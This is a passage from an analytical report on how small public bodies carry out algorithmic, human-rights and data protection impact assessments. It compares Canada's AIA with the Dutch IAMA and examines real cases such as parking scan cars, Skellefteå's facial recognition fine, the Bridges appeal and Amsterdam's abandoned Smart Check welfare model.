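A town of 20,000 could probably find those hours a few times a year, but it may not have the right people. The guidance calls for at least two participants who understand the technology and can question it, so that the group doesn't rely on one person. The town may not have even one such person. The supplier's developer can join, but then the person who best understands the tool works for the company selling it.

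The data protection officer can take the lawyer's place, which would suit a town with one overworked lawyer. But the officer also has to give independent advice on the DPIA, and the IAMA group's answers are used in the DPIA, so she would be reviewing text she helped write. A small town may have to accept this, but it should at least ask someone else to look at the parts she worked on.

### One failure in both formats: the parking scan car

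The two formats are easier to compare using a system with a known failure, such as the scan cars that several Dutch municipalities use to check paid parking. The cars photograph number plates, and software checks each plate against payment and permit records. If it finds no payment or permit, an employee reviews the case and can impose a fine.

van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, a booklet from the Utrecht University group that developed the IAMA, describe what this does to people with a disabled parking badge. They display the badge behind the windscreen, where the scan car doesn't recognise it, so they regularly get fines they don't owe. Municipalities have tried to solve this with a digital badge linked to a number plate. But the link works in only one municipality, so holders have to register again when they park in another. If several carers drive a disabled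 child, someone has to move the badge from one plate to the next during the day. The solution has shifted work from the municipality to people who already have more to deal with than most.

A reader of the supplier's accuracy figures could easily miss the problem. Suppose the car checks 100,000 parked cars in a year, and 500 of them have a paper badge and no other permit. It reads every plate correctly and flags all 500, so the supplier can report perfect plate recognition. Even if the supplier counted the 500 as errors, the error rate would be only 0.5%, although the system was wrong about every car in this group.

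#### The badge in the AIA

An official who used the AIA to assess the scan car would be asked early on whether anyone has assessed if the system creates barriers for people with disabilities. Later questions cover whether the department has tested the system for clients with different disabilities, which groups will suffer the most, and how badly a wrong result could affect someone. Others cover consulting the people affected.

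With so many prompts, an official who knows how the badges work would find the problem hard to miss. But someone who associates accessibility with screen readers and font sizes might answer that the scan car creates no barriers, since drivers don't have to operate it. An official can also answer truthfully that nobody has assessed the barriers, and then doesn't have to describe them. The question about testing is stricter, because a "no" requires an explanation.

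The official might also never fill in the form, having decided that the directive doesn't apply. Canada's directive doesn't cover systems that apply straightforward legal criteria without replacing anyone's judgement, and a manager could argue that a scan car only looks up whether a driver has paid. The better argument is that the directive does cover the car, because it replaces a parking warden who looked through the windscreen and used judgement about what was there.

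#### The badge in the IAMA

The IAMA's questions mention disability only once, in the human rights part, where the lawyer checks whether the algorithm makes a distinction covered by equal treatment law. The examples of such law include the Dutch act on disability and chronic illness. A careful lawyer would probably find the problem there, but perhaps weeks after the first session.

The group could find this problem much sooner by discussing what happens after the software finds no payment. Someone only has to ask what the employee sees on the screen and whether the badge is visible in the photo. A former parking warden would probably raise this within ten minutes, while a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer who have never checked a parked car might spend the whole session on privacy. The guidance suggests inviting someone who knows the field and, where possible, interest groups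 or residents, who can also contribute without attending the sessions.

| | Canada's AIA | IAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Most direct prompt | Several questions about disability | One question about equal treatment law, plus open discussion of the process |
| Who has to know about the badge | The official, or someone the official consults | Anyone in the group |
| If nobody knows | The lowest-scoring answer | An action point, if the group notices the gap |
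| People needed | One at a minimum | Four to seven |
| Staff time | About nine hours (a guess) | 20 to 42 hours in meetings, plus legal research |
| Result if they find the problem | More points, and possibly a higher level | Advice with conditions, such as solving it before launch |

The AIA seems more likely to expose the problem when one person does the assessment alone, because it mentions disability, while the IAMA mostly relies on someone thinking of it. I expect most small bodies to work this way most of the time. The IAMA seems better for deciding what to do about the problem, because a group that includes a badge holder could predict that a digital badge would be a nuisance, which no score would reveal. This comparison is based on the wording of the questions, and real teams might behave differently.

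One of the Dutch municipalities did carry out both an IAMA and a DPIA on its scan car. The measures van den Berg and van Berkel describe mainly protect privacy, for instance by preventing the municipality from linking a scanned plate to a person. They point out that badge holders can still be worse off than other drivers. They don't report whether the group discussed the badge, so we can't tell whether it missed the problem or found it and couldn't solve it.

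The DPIA is easy to get wrong here for a different reason. Privacy officers are used to looking for data that an organisation shouldn't collect, but the scan car harms badge holders because it collects too little. Article 35 of the GDPR covers risks to all rights and freedoms, so a DPIA should include unfair fines, which an official could miss by working through the usual privacy questions.

### What a template can and can't supply

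Both formats are templates because someone else has already chosen the questions. This helps a small body most by covering issues its staff might miss. An official who would never have thought of disability, for example, has to consider it at least briefly. Coverage still depends on what the template's developers thought of, so the IAMA includes a question about concerns that the group hasn't discussed enough.

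A template also makes assessments more consistent, so a councillor who has read one knows where to look in the next. But officials can still answer the same questions differently. In seven of the AIA's questions, the official rates an impact as little, moderate, high or very high. If each step is worth a point or two, an official who rates everything one step lower than a colleague would score 7 to 14 points lower. In the earlier example, nine points were enough to change the level.

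A template can save a lot of time, especially if it already covers the kind of system being assessed. Suppose a national association wrote a model assessment for scan cars that every town could use. It could describe the cameras, the lookup, the deletion of images, the relevant laws and the badge problem. But the association couldn't know how many badge holders each town has, whether visitors can register a badge from elsewhere, which streets near the clinic have paid parking, or how long the town takes to cancel a wrong fine.

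If a full assessment takes 40 hours, perhaps 25 go into the general part and 15 into the local part. Model text for the general part would cut the work to 15 hours plus a couple of hours of reading. The main danger of good templates is probably that an official can skip the local part too, finish in two hours, and produce an assessment that looks almost the same. The filled-in GovAI supplier forms had a similar weakness, since answers in the performance box often contained no test results.

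A template should leave the local fields empty and ask for a source and a date in each. For example, a town could write "About 600 badge holders, according to the permit office, March 2027", which is short and can be checked by a colleague. The town should also be able to submit the form with "unknown" in a field.

### Fitting several assessments together

A town that uses the debt tool may need a DPIA now and a FRIA later, and a Dutch town may want to do an IAMA as well. Even the national agencies that use risk-selection software find this confusing. Most of the organisations that Drouen and colleagues interviewed do DPIAs, and a growing number also do IAMAs. But these organisations struggled to work out how the two relate, how much detail to include, and whether to assess connected uses of data separately or together. They wanted a more integrated assessment because the two partly overlap.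 Very few had written down when staff should do each assessment.

This evidence comes from what the organisations said in group interviews, and the researchers didn't examine the tools or assessments. The complaint is still plausible, since the interviewees had no obvious reason to make themselves look disorganised. If agencies with specialists struggle with two forms, a town that has a data protection officer for one day a week is unlikely to manage three.

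Some of the agencies had combined the work. One had made ethics a chapter of its DPIA process, with a quick scan and a set of questions. Another had based its own ethical check on the IAMA and carried it out after the preliminary research on a new risk profile. Both approaches add a few questions to a process staff already know, which is probably easier for a small body than running a second one.

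The IAMA instructs the group to use its IAMA answers when it fills in the DPIA, while the amended AI Act allows the town to refer to its DPIA in the FRIA. The town can do the DPIA before or after the rights assessment, but it should write the description of the tool only once. Otherwise it will update one version after the supplier's next release and forget the other. The IAMA guidance warns that a reference is useful only if the reader can open the document. If the town publishes its assessment, it should replace references to internal files with the text itself.

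For the debt tool, a good DPIA would already cover most of the process, the data and the likely harms. It would probably lack three things that a FRIA needs:

- how long and how often the town will use the tool;
- how staff will oversee it according to the supplier's instructions;
- who will act if something goes wrong, and where residents can complain.

A combined form could add these headings and a broader question about rights other than privacy to the DPIA. That question would have to ask who the system could treat unfairly, or the assessment would miss the badge problem again.

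The EU hasn't finished its own templates for this. The standard DPIA form is only a draft, and the AI Office has no deadline for its FRIA questionnaire. Our town can't wait for either if it wants to use the debt tool soon. It can reduce the later work by adding the three headings now, with help from the FRIA guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

A combined form also needs one review date that suits the riskiest part. One of the Dutch agencies repeated its DPIA and security check every three years. The interviewee considered this too long for risk-selection tools and suggested using the DPIA to set a shorter period for the technical parts of risky systems. The town could do this with one line on the first page, such as "Test again after every update, and at least once a year".

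### Drafting with a language model

Officials who are short of time can sensibly use a language model for some of the work on the form. A model can turn the supplier's 80-page manual into a description of the process, and it can spot that the town keeps scores for one year according to the DPIA but three according to the contract. An official can check both results against the documents in a few minutes.

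A model could also help an official identify more of the people a system might harm. If asked about a parking scan car, it might well mention people with disabled badges, since journalists and researchers have written about them. This would help an official who works alone and hasn't thought of them. But the model has no information about how many badge holders the town has or whether anyone has tested the photos. If the form has a field for this, the model may fill it with a reassuring line such as "The municipality takes appropriate measures to ensure equal treatment".

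The town can reduce this risk by instructing the model to write "unknown" wherever the documents don't contain the answer. After an official has written the draft, the town can also have the model mark every sentence that would be equally true of another town or tool. The official then has to replace each marked sentence with a fact or delete it. The model will mark some sentences wrongly, but the official can spot these mistakes at once.

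A model might improve the text of an assessment without improving the assessors' judgement, so a longer assessment that lists more risks doesn't show that they judged better. A fairer test would use systems that a public body already runs and whose faults it has learned about from complaints. Some officials would assess these systems from the documents that existed before launch, and others would do the same with a model's help. Nobody in either group should have dealt with the complaints.

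Suppose the systems have 12 known faults, and the officials find five without the model and seven with it. If the model's drafts also contain 40 other risks, and an official needs ten minutes to check each one, finding the two extra faults takes nearly seven hours of checking. That time could be well spent if one of the two is as serious as the badge problem, but wasted if both are trivial. If the officials stop checking after the first ten, some of the real faults may be among the 30 they never read.

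The faults should be ones that were never in the news. A model trained on news stories about wrongly fined badge holders could identify that problem from memory, so its success would reveal little about how it would perform on the debt tool.

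## How good the completed assessments are

To judge how good a finished assessment is, someone has to get the document and read it critically. Regulators, auditors, researchers and a few journalists have done this, usually for one assessment at a time. Most of those assessments came from bodies far larger than our invented town.

### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have scored a set of public bodies' DPIAs or Canadian AIAs against a common rubric. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a research review, found only four quantitative studies. An older paper, *Privacy impact assessment reports*, compares the strengths and weaknesses of published reports from five countries. Scoring would be feasible, since Kuehnert and colleagues scored the GovAI supplier forms and Canada's AIAs all follow one format.

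One obstacle is that the people who write assessments don't share a standard for quality. In an interview study, *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), 12 of 26 practitioners had no explicit criterion for whether a DPIA was good enough. Three others looked for a clear document that an outsider could audit. Ten of 21 participants said that organisations don't publish their DPIAs, which makes outside audits difficult.

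The assessments that outsiders can read are not a random sample. Public bodies can often withhold assessments that embarrass them, so the published ones are probably better than average. The ones that reach a court or a regulator are probably worse, because people tend to complain about systems that already worry them. The evidence can therefore show which faults occur, but not how often.

A document can also be better or worse than the review behind it. A team may test a system for months and then fill in the form hastily, and a fluent assessment may be written without any testing.

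### One Canadian assessment up close

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for employment insurance claims. The department pays this insurance and has to recalculate a claim whenever new information arrives, which has produced about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained the model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the files with no predicted change, and officers can start with the others.

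The best answer explains why the effect on people's economic interests would be small. The department wrote that the model correctly identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", and that the worst case is a claim "eligible for a higher benefit rate" that the model marks as unchanged. The answer is specific to this system, identifies who loses and how, and includes a number that somebody could check.

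The 90% figure is still ambiguous. Suppose the model sorts 100,000 files, of which 80,000 need no change. If it recognises 90% of those 80,000, officers will check 8,000 files unnecessarily, but we don't know how many of the other 20,000 the model closes by mistake. If instead 90% of the files it marks as unchanged really are, and it marks 80,000, then 8,000 of the closed files should have led to a change. Some of those people are owed money. The department had some grounds for rating the effect as "little to no impact", because the claims are finished or dormant, staff spot-check closed files at random, and an officer recalculates if the claimant asks. But people who don't know they were underpaid are unlikely to ask.

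The weakest answers are about rights. Asked why the model would have little effect on people's rights and freedoms, the department wrote that it "aims to reduce the backlog of recalculation work items". The department used the same two sentences about the backlog to answer six questions. They fit the questions about public benefits and expected improvements, but in response to the questions about equality, dignity and privacy, they explain only why the model is good for the department. The question about people's health and the one about the environment share another answer, about letting officers focus on files that matter.

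Some answers contradict each other or avoid the question. The department answered in the risk part that the system connects to other IT systems. In the mitigation part, it earned a point for answering that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. When asked for the criteria the model uses, it named only the technique, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. When asked how it removes people's identities from the data, it wrote only "Create a primary key". A primary key is a unique number for each record, and adding one doesn't make a record anonymous.

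The form gives departments little incentive to do better. The system scored 30 points, which put it at level I, where no outside expert has to review it. Questions about data accounted for 18 of those points, and the five ratings of its effects on people and the environment accounted for one each. The written explanations don't count towards the score, so the department faced no penalty for pasting the same paragraph. An attentive colleague could have found most of these faults in an hour.

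### Text that isn't about the people affected

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions and agencies, collected 17 of their finished DPIAs. They ranged from five to 55 pages, averaging just over 16. EDPS (2020) judged five pages too short for a meaningful analysis, but was more concerned that some institutions struggled to see risk from the point of view of the people whose data they use. Several had assessed security cameras at buildings on likely protest routes, but almost none of these DPIAs mentioned that cameras might deter people from demonstrating, an example given in the regulator's guidance. By contrast, an assessment of health data in a rare disease network covered how publicity could affect a patient's career.

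Bedfordshire Police, an English force, showed the same confusion when it assessed a data project with the US software company Palantir. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, the disadvantages it listed included "skepticism or resistance from the public", which is a risk to the project. For the debt tool, the equivalent would be to list bad publicity for the town but not the harm to a tenant if the housing department learned of her unpaid energy bills.

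Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2025), in *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*, found that the first DPIA for Germany's national coronavirus app dealt only briefly with the organisation that runs the system, the most important potential attacker in data protection terms. Officials find it easier to imagine a hacker than a colleague who misuses the data or a successor who wants it for another purpose.

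In the documents Bagchi studied from Dutch cities, the text about the law was the most generic. A public body needs a legal ground to process personal data, usually a task that a statute gives it. Bagchi found no ground in some documents and only a weak one in others. Utrecht's project against organised crime used data on debts, school dropout, contacts with the police, and family members. As its legal ground, the project relied on the mayor's general duty to maintain public order, which could justify almost any project. For another project, Utrecht cited a provision on criminal data without arguing that the provision applied to the city.

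Amsterdam's DIAfragma project is the closest to our town's debt tool. The city reused residents' data to find people who might qualify for financial support. Officials admitted in the minutes of an ethics discussion that they were still looking for the legal basis and thought they were ahead of the legislature. Bagchi calls this knowingly breaking the law. At least the officials wrote the problem down, so a councillor who read the minutes could have objected. A good purpose isn't a legal ground, so our town would face the same question about its legal basis.

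The cities did better on routine data protection. They usually justified their choice of data and almost always set a date for deleting it, although Bagchi couldn't check whether they kept to it. Amsterdam removed year of birth from the training data of its welfare fraud model after advice from its participation council, which represents residents. These parts may be stronger because privacy officers have been answering questions about data use and deletion for years.

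### Claims without tests behind them

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that national bodies were using. Three met all of its basic requirements, which it had developed with many government organisations because the government had none. The audit covered how the organisations managed their algorithms, not how well they wrote assessments. But an organisation that has never tested its algorithm for bias has no evidence on bias to put in an assessment.

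The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where and when crime was likely. The National Office for Identity Data could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It also had not assessed the consequences for data protection. The office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff could access the algorithm and its data.

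The three algorithms that passed were not all trivial. One helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but the three passes show that the requirements were achievable.

Bagchi found that the four Dutch cities hardly ever tested whether an algorithm achieved its goal. Groningen was an exception, as it evaluates its welfare fraud filter every year. In 2024 it reported that the filter had flagged 24% of the cases in which the city changed, paused or stopped a benefit, while the rest came from other sources. The city can compare that result with the number of people it investigated for no reason, as an assessment needs to do.

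Amsterdam reported in its documents that 95% of welfare applicants filled in the form unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asks why the city wanted a model to select applications for investigation instead of fixing that first. If the city had seriously assessed alternatives, it would have compared the model with a clearer form.

The Canadian format may itself discourage evidence. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that only nine of the AIA's 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. It studies the AIA for a system that sorts applications for visitor visas to Canada and automatically approves some of them on eligibility. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses a completed AIA for a tool that reads employee reviews, and finds that it contains little about why the system might cause harm. But the employment insurance department did have room to explain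 itself, and it repeated the paragraph about the backlog there.

The immigration department rated the visa system's impact on rights as "little to no", because it automates only positive findings and officers make every refusal. This reasoning covers decisions but not delays. Das and colleagues also read online discussions among applicants, who described how waiting affected a job offer or a parent's visit before a birth. The posts can't show that the sorting caused any delay, and people who post about visas are not typical applicants. But the department could have used its own records to check how much longer people wait if the system puts them in a slower group.

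### Review by someone outside the project

In the DPIAs Bagchi read, the data protection officer's advice was often hard to find. Some cities said they had worked it into the text, so readers can't tell whether the officer had objected. In other cases, it was unclear whether anyone had asked the officer. A short note would fix this, such as "The officer advised against using health insurance data. We followed this advice."

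The EDPS survey shows why data protection officers' advice can disappear. Of the 40 EU institutions that replied, 11 reported that their officer helps draft the DPIA, and only five reported that the officer reviews the finished text. Several officers complained that departments expected them to do most of the writing. One had noticed that departments "toned down" the risks or chose measures for their own convenience, and didn't document those decisions. Another did the job part-time and was also the agency's legal officer.

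Outside consultants don't reliably solve this. Six of 39 institutions had used them for parts of a DPIA. One found that IT security firms saw DPIAs as new business but lacked the data protection skills. Another found that its own staff still had to guide the work closely. A small body that hires consultants should probably pay them for a few hours of criticism of its own draft instead of a finished document.

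A reviewer can add details that an AIA mostly leaves out, as happened with Canada's visa system. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reported that the system used a decision tree, which the department retrained every three months, and described how the department trained and tested it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, and the department replied that it preferred one it could explain. But the review mainly covered the modelling, so it wouldn't have caught a problem with how officers used the results.

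Departments could also once keep such reviews private. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies noted in a staff paper, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, that the directive did not require departments to publish anything about a review or specify when to have it done. They proposed a published summary and a review before launch.

### Skellefteå's trial with 22 pupils

The best-documented failure by a local body comes from Skellefteå, a municipality of about 72,000 people in northern Sweden. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered their classroom at an upper secondary school, and software matched their faces against stored photos to record attendance. The data protection authority, Datainspektionen, learned of the trial from the media. Its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), fined the municipal school board 200,000 kronor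 (about €20,000), where the maximum for a Swedish public authority is 10 million kronor.

The board did take some care over security and permission. It kept the data on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked cabinet. It obtained explicit approval from the pupils' guardians, and pupils who preferred not to take part could have their attendance recorded in the usual way.

Datainspektionen held that the approval wasn't valid consent, because pupils depend on the school for grades, study grants and their future education, and so can't freely refuse. The school had a legal duty to record attendance, but no law explicitly allowed it to use biometric data to do so. The method was also more intrusive than the purpose required. The board had argued that the law requires efficient administration, but the authority did not accept this as a justification.

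The authority also found that the board had not met the requirements for a DPIA or consulted the authority beforehand. The Swedish DPA's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), an English summary, describes this as a failure to do an adequate impact assessment. An adequate one would have had to consider whether pupils could really say no and whether a teacher could call the register instead. Answering those questions takes no technical knowledge. A small body that can't answer them can ask the regulator, which normally has eight weeks to reply and can take six more.

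The board's case for the cameras also needed checking. It estimated that calling the register took ten minutes a lesson and that facial recognition would save 17,280 hours a year at this school. That is 103,680 lessons a year, or nearly 580 on each of about 180 school days. With five lessons a day for each class, the school would need about 115 classes. The estimate also assumes that the cameras would take up none of the teachers' time. There may be a good explanation, but checking the arithmetic would have shown that one was needed.

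The trial's small scale did not excuse the board either, because the GDPR makes no exception for pilots. A court upheld the fine in 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

### Two large police forces

South Wales Police has several thousand officers and staff, but its assessment of a facial recognition trial failed too. The force's cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, whose face they may have scanned twice, sued. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) shows how closely judges can read such assessments.

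The force's first privacy impact assessment allowed the watchlist to include wanted people, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The Court of Appeal noted that the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later DPIA left that category out, so the force's documents were inconsistent about who could be on the list. To explain where the cameras could go, the force wrote in the DPIA that it was testing the technology and had used it at "all event types", from concerts to indoor arenas. The court said this described past use and did not limit future use.

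A town could easily make the same mistake by writing "The welfare department uses the scores to offer help," which describes current practice, instead of "No other department may receive the scores," which sets a limit that residents can hold the town to.

Bridges' lawyers also argued that the DPIA didn't recognise that the cameras process the faces of people who are not on any watchlist, and that it did not address freedom of assembly and expression. EDPS found the second gap in the camera assessments too. The court held that the force had failed to carry out a proper DPIA and had not complied with its duty to consider equality (Tomlinson, 2020, *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*).

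A lower court had accepted the same DPIA, which "just about passed muster" in the words of *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. The lower court had asked only whether the force had proceeded on a "demonstrably false" basis or in a way that was "clearly lacking". Since two courts disagreed about one document, two officials scoring the same DPIA could too, so any future rubric would need testing with several readers.

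London's Metropolitan Police, the UK's largest force, produced a much-criticised data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in 2026. HR Grapevine's *Automated suspicion* (2026) reports that the force ran a pilot using Palantir's software to analyse staff sickness, absence and overtime. The force had earlier declined to confirm that it used Palantir's technology. Adshead (2026) examined the DPIA in *Met Palantir pilot* and found that the force had not consulted its staff or compared competing suppliers. The data included health information and criminal offence data, and the pilot had stretched to six months.

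Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for not consulting, since the force could have reached everyone affected by internal email. A member of parliament asked whether the data protection officer had reviewed and re-approved the DPIA as the pilot grew. The minister replied that the Home Office doesn't review police forces' DPIAs and did not hold the information (Parallel Parliament, *Metropolitan Police*, 2026). *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Palantir returned to the force for a pilot in December 2026, after the mayor had blocked an earlier deal.

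The same force can write a longer assessment. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* for retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images, runs to about 32 pages and has separate sections on the main impacts, individual rights and sign-off. These headings don't prove that the assessment is good, but the force evidently has people who know what a full DPIA should cover.

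### Which faults come from being small

The table lists five of these cases and the shortage that could best explain each. The last column is a judgement, since none of the sources investigated the causes.

| Body | System | Fault | Shortage that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå school board | Facial recognition for attendance | No adequate assessment, invalid consent | Legal expertise |
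| Employment and Social Development Canada | Sorting of old benefit claims | Pasted and contradictory answers | None obvious, though nobody had to review it |
| Dutch National Office for Identity Data | Passport photo checks | Data protection consequences not assessed, supplier's algorithm not verifiable | Access to facts |
| South Wales Police | Facial recognition in public | No proper DPIA, no limits on place or watchlist | None obvious |
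| Metropolitan Police | Analysis of staff data | Staff not consulted, suppliers not compared | None obvious |

Generic text, thin legal grounds, risks described from the organisation's point of view and loosely defined pilots all occur in assessments by bodies with lawyers and data specialists. More staff would not have prevented most of these flaws. They seem to arise more because people had already decided to use the system and then had to fill in a form. This is close to Selbst's prediction that organisations would interpret the duty through their ordinary concerns.

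This is also fairly good news for small bodies, because the remedies are cheap. Our town's official doesn't need a statistician to write about the tenant instead of the town, state which uses are forbidden, and give the trial an end date and its own assessment.

Two faults probably are worse in smaller bodies. One is the lack of independent review, because a town whose data protection officer works one day a week can hardly keep her from reviewing text she helped write. The other is difficulty checking a supplier's system. A national office responsible for passport photos couldn't do this, so a town of 20,000 is unlikely to manage it without help.

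Small bodies' assessments also have fewer critical readers. Bridges had the support of lawyers and a campaign, and Computer Weekly, a national trade magazine, examined the Metropolitan Police's DPIA. A small town's weak assessment of a debt tool might never be read by anyone outside the town hall. The small number of known failures among small bodies therefore doesn't show that their assessments are better.

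## Whether assessments change what public bodies do

The fourth test of a meaningful assessment is whether it could change the decision. The best evidence would be a count of the systems that public bodies stopped, altered or limited because of an assessment, but nobody seems to publish one. The known cases are also skewed towards systems that went ahead. If an official drops an idea after reading a draft DPIA, there is no system to register or complain about, and the draft usually goes unpublished. Outsiders therefore probably underestimate how often assessments change decisions.

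### Who decides, and what a signature can settle

The decision on the debt tool starts with a finished draft, the data protection officer's advice and a list of problems the town hasn't solved. The officer can't veto the tool, even under rules that give the officer's advice great weight, such as those Gemeente Eindhoven (2024) published. In our town, the head of welfare wants the tool, so an alderman who has to answer to the council would be a better person to sign.

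A signature can settle some open problems but not others.

| Open problem with the debt tool | What the town can do |
|---|---|
| Some residents will find the phone call intrusive | The alderman can accept this in writing and give a reason |
| Fraud inspectors could open the scores | The town should block their access before launch. If it can't, and the risk stays high, it must consult the regulator first |
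| No law clearly allows the town to reuse health insurance arrears | Nobody can accept this by signing. The town has to leave out the data or drop the tool |

The town itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, so an official in a hurry can avoid consulting the regulator by writing "medium". The regulator can take up to 14 weeks to reply, so the temptation to do this is strong if the subsidy expires in December. The town can reduce that temptation by including those weeks in the purchasing schedule from the start.

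If the alderman overrules the data protection officer, the note on the officer's advice should also give the reason. Officers sometimes have to ask for it. Gemeente Helmond released documents about a project with several partners, though the project may not have involved AI. In them, the city's officer asked whether somebody had decided not to follow the advice and, if so, why. The officer also warned that the project broke the GDPR and asked whether the city had considered the possible fine.

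Larger cities can also be vague about who decides. Bagchi cites a 2023 report by Amsterdam's audit office, which found that the city's executive left hard decisions about whether to use certain algorithms to others, although the audit office considered them political.

### Signs that the decision came first

The easiest check is to compare dates. If the town signed the contract on 2 April and the DPIA is dated 14 May, the assessment probably couldn't have stopped the purchase. It could still have limited how the town uses the tool, and if the contract has a free exit clause, the town could still cancel. The dates are therefore a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove that the assessment had no effect.

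Other signs take a little more reading to find, such as a budget that already includes the savings or a document whose only alternative is "do nothing". Another is a purpose written after the tool was chosen, which suggests that nobody used that purpose to choose the tool. Bagchi found that cities often introduced algorithms for enforcement, added a care purpose afterwards, and then did little with it.

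A town could also add one field to the form: "What did we change because of this assessment?" For the waste-collection chatbot, "nothing" may be a good answer. If the answer is "nothing" for all of the town's last ten assessments of high-risk systems, the assessments are probably box-ticking.

### Breda went ahead without a legal basis

Breda combined data from different sources to look for fraud and organised crime in deprived neighbourhoods, and officials then made intrusive home visits. The city's data protection officer advised against this. According to Bagchi, the city told the investigative news site Follow the Money that it had continued despite knowing it had no legal basis.

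Breda had the information and expertise it needed, since the officer had identified the problem and the city understood it. It also had an independent reviewer, but nobody had both the power and the wish to act on the advice. The method may not count as AI, because much of it was matching records, but the city needed a legal basis either way.

Breda was not the only case. For *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024), the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its local partners sent information requests to 21 municipalities. They found at least six profiling projects in Hoge Vucht, Breda's poorest neighbourhood. In Venlo, the data protection officer had criticised a project that targeted migrant workers, and internal documents described ignoring privacy law as a "political decision". Officials in Kerkrade, a town of roughly 45,000 people, used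 risk indicators such as being a single mother on welfare whose child's father was unknown.

In November 2023, after months of this reporting, the Dutch government announced that it would halt all neighbourhood projects to detect benefit fraud. Lighthouse Reports has an interest in showing that its work had an effect, but the timing makes this plausible. By its account, insiders had been warning about such projects for more than a decade, so publicity seems to have achieved something that internal advice had not. The Kerkrade case also shows that a small town can attract critical readers, at least when a regional newspaper investigates.

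Breda has since adopted a data protection policy, *Strategisch beleid voor Gegevensbescherming 2024-2027* (Gemeente Breda, 2024), which commits the city to account for its data protection primarily to its internal supervisor, the data protection officer. Whether this works will depend on how the city responds the next time the officer objects.

### Amsterdam stopped after a pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best-documented case of a municipality abandoning a system it had built. The city started designing it in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate, which caseworkers did by hand. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

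Fraud investigators and data scientists worked on the system for years. The city did a human rights assessment and consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission, the consulting firm Deloitte and a university AI lab. The officer, the commission and Deloitte approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, did not. After three meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should discontinue the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response and carried on.

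Before using its welfare fraud model on real decisions, Amsterdam ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage. It is an independent analysis based on results the city supplied.

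| Stage | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | People without Dutch nationality (30% more likely), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely), and men |
| Corrected model, on past applications | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities, but still men |
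| Corrected model, live pilot, June to August 2023 | Women (22% more likely) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the first model, the city weighted past cases in the training data by the applicant's nationality. This worked in the test but not in the pilot, where the bias reversed. The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. This may be partly because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

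The result also depends on how one measures bias. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But of the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. A supplier could truthfully report whichever comparison looks better, so a town buying such a tool should ask for both. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

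After nearly 1,600 live applications, the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Instead, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with an enormous bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, political pressure was also mounting. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

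I think Amsterdam's assessment of Smart Check passes the fourth test, although late and expensively. The documents and approvals didn't stop Smart Check, and the city went ahead over the objections of the people it affected. City councillors only heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start. But the city measured the harm, had decided beforehand what the model must achieve, and had a politician willing to stop. Stopping didn't make the process fair, because Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

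### Whether a small town could have done the same

A town of 20,000 couldn't have paid for it. Amsterdam spent about 60 cents per resident, but the same total would cost the town about €27 per resident. Amsterdam hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Scaled to the town's population, that is about €53,000 a year, so the town would need ten years to recover the cost. In practice, it would buy a tool instead of building one.

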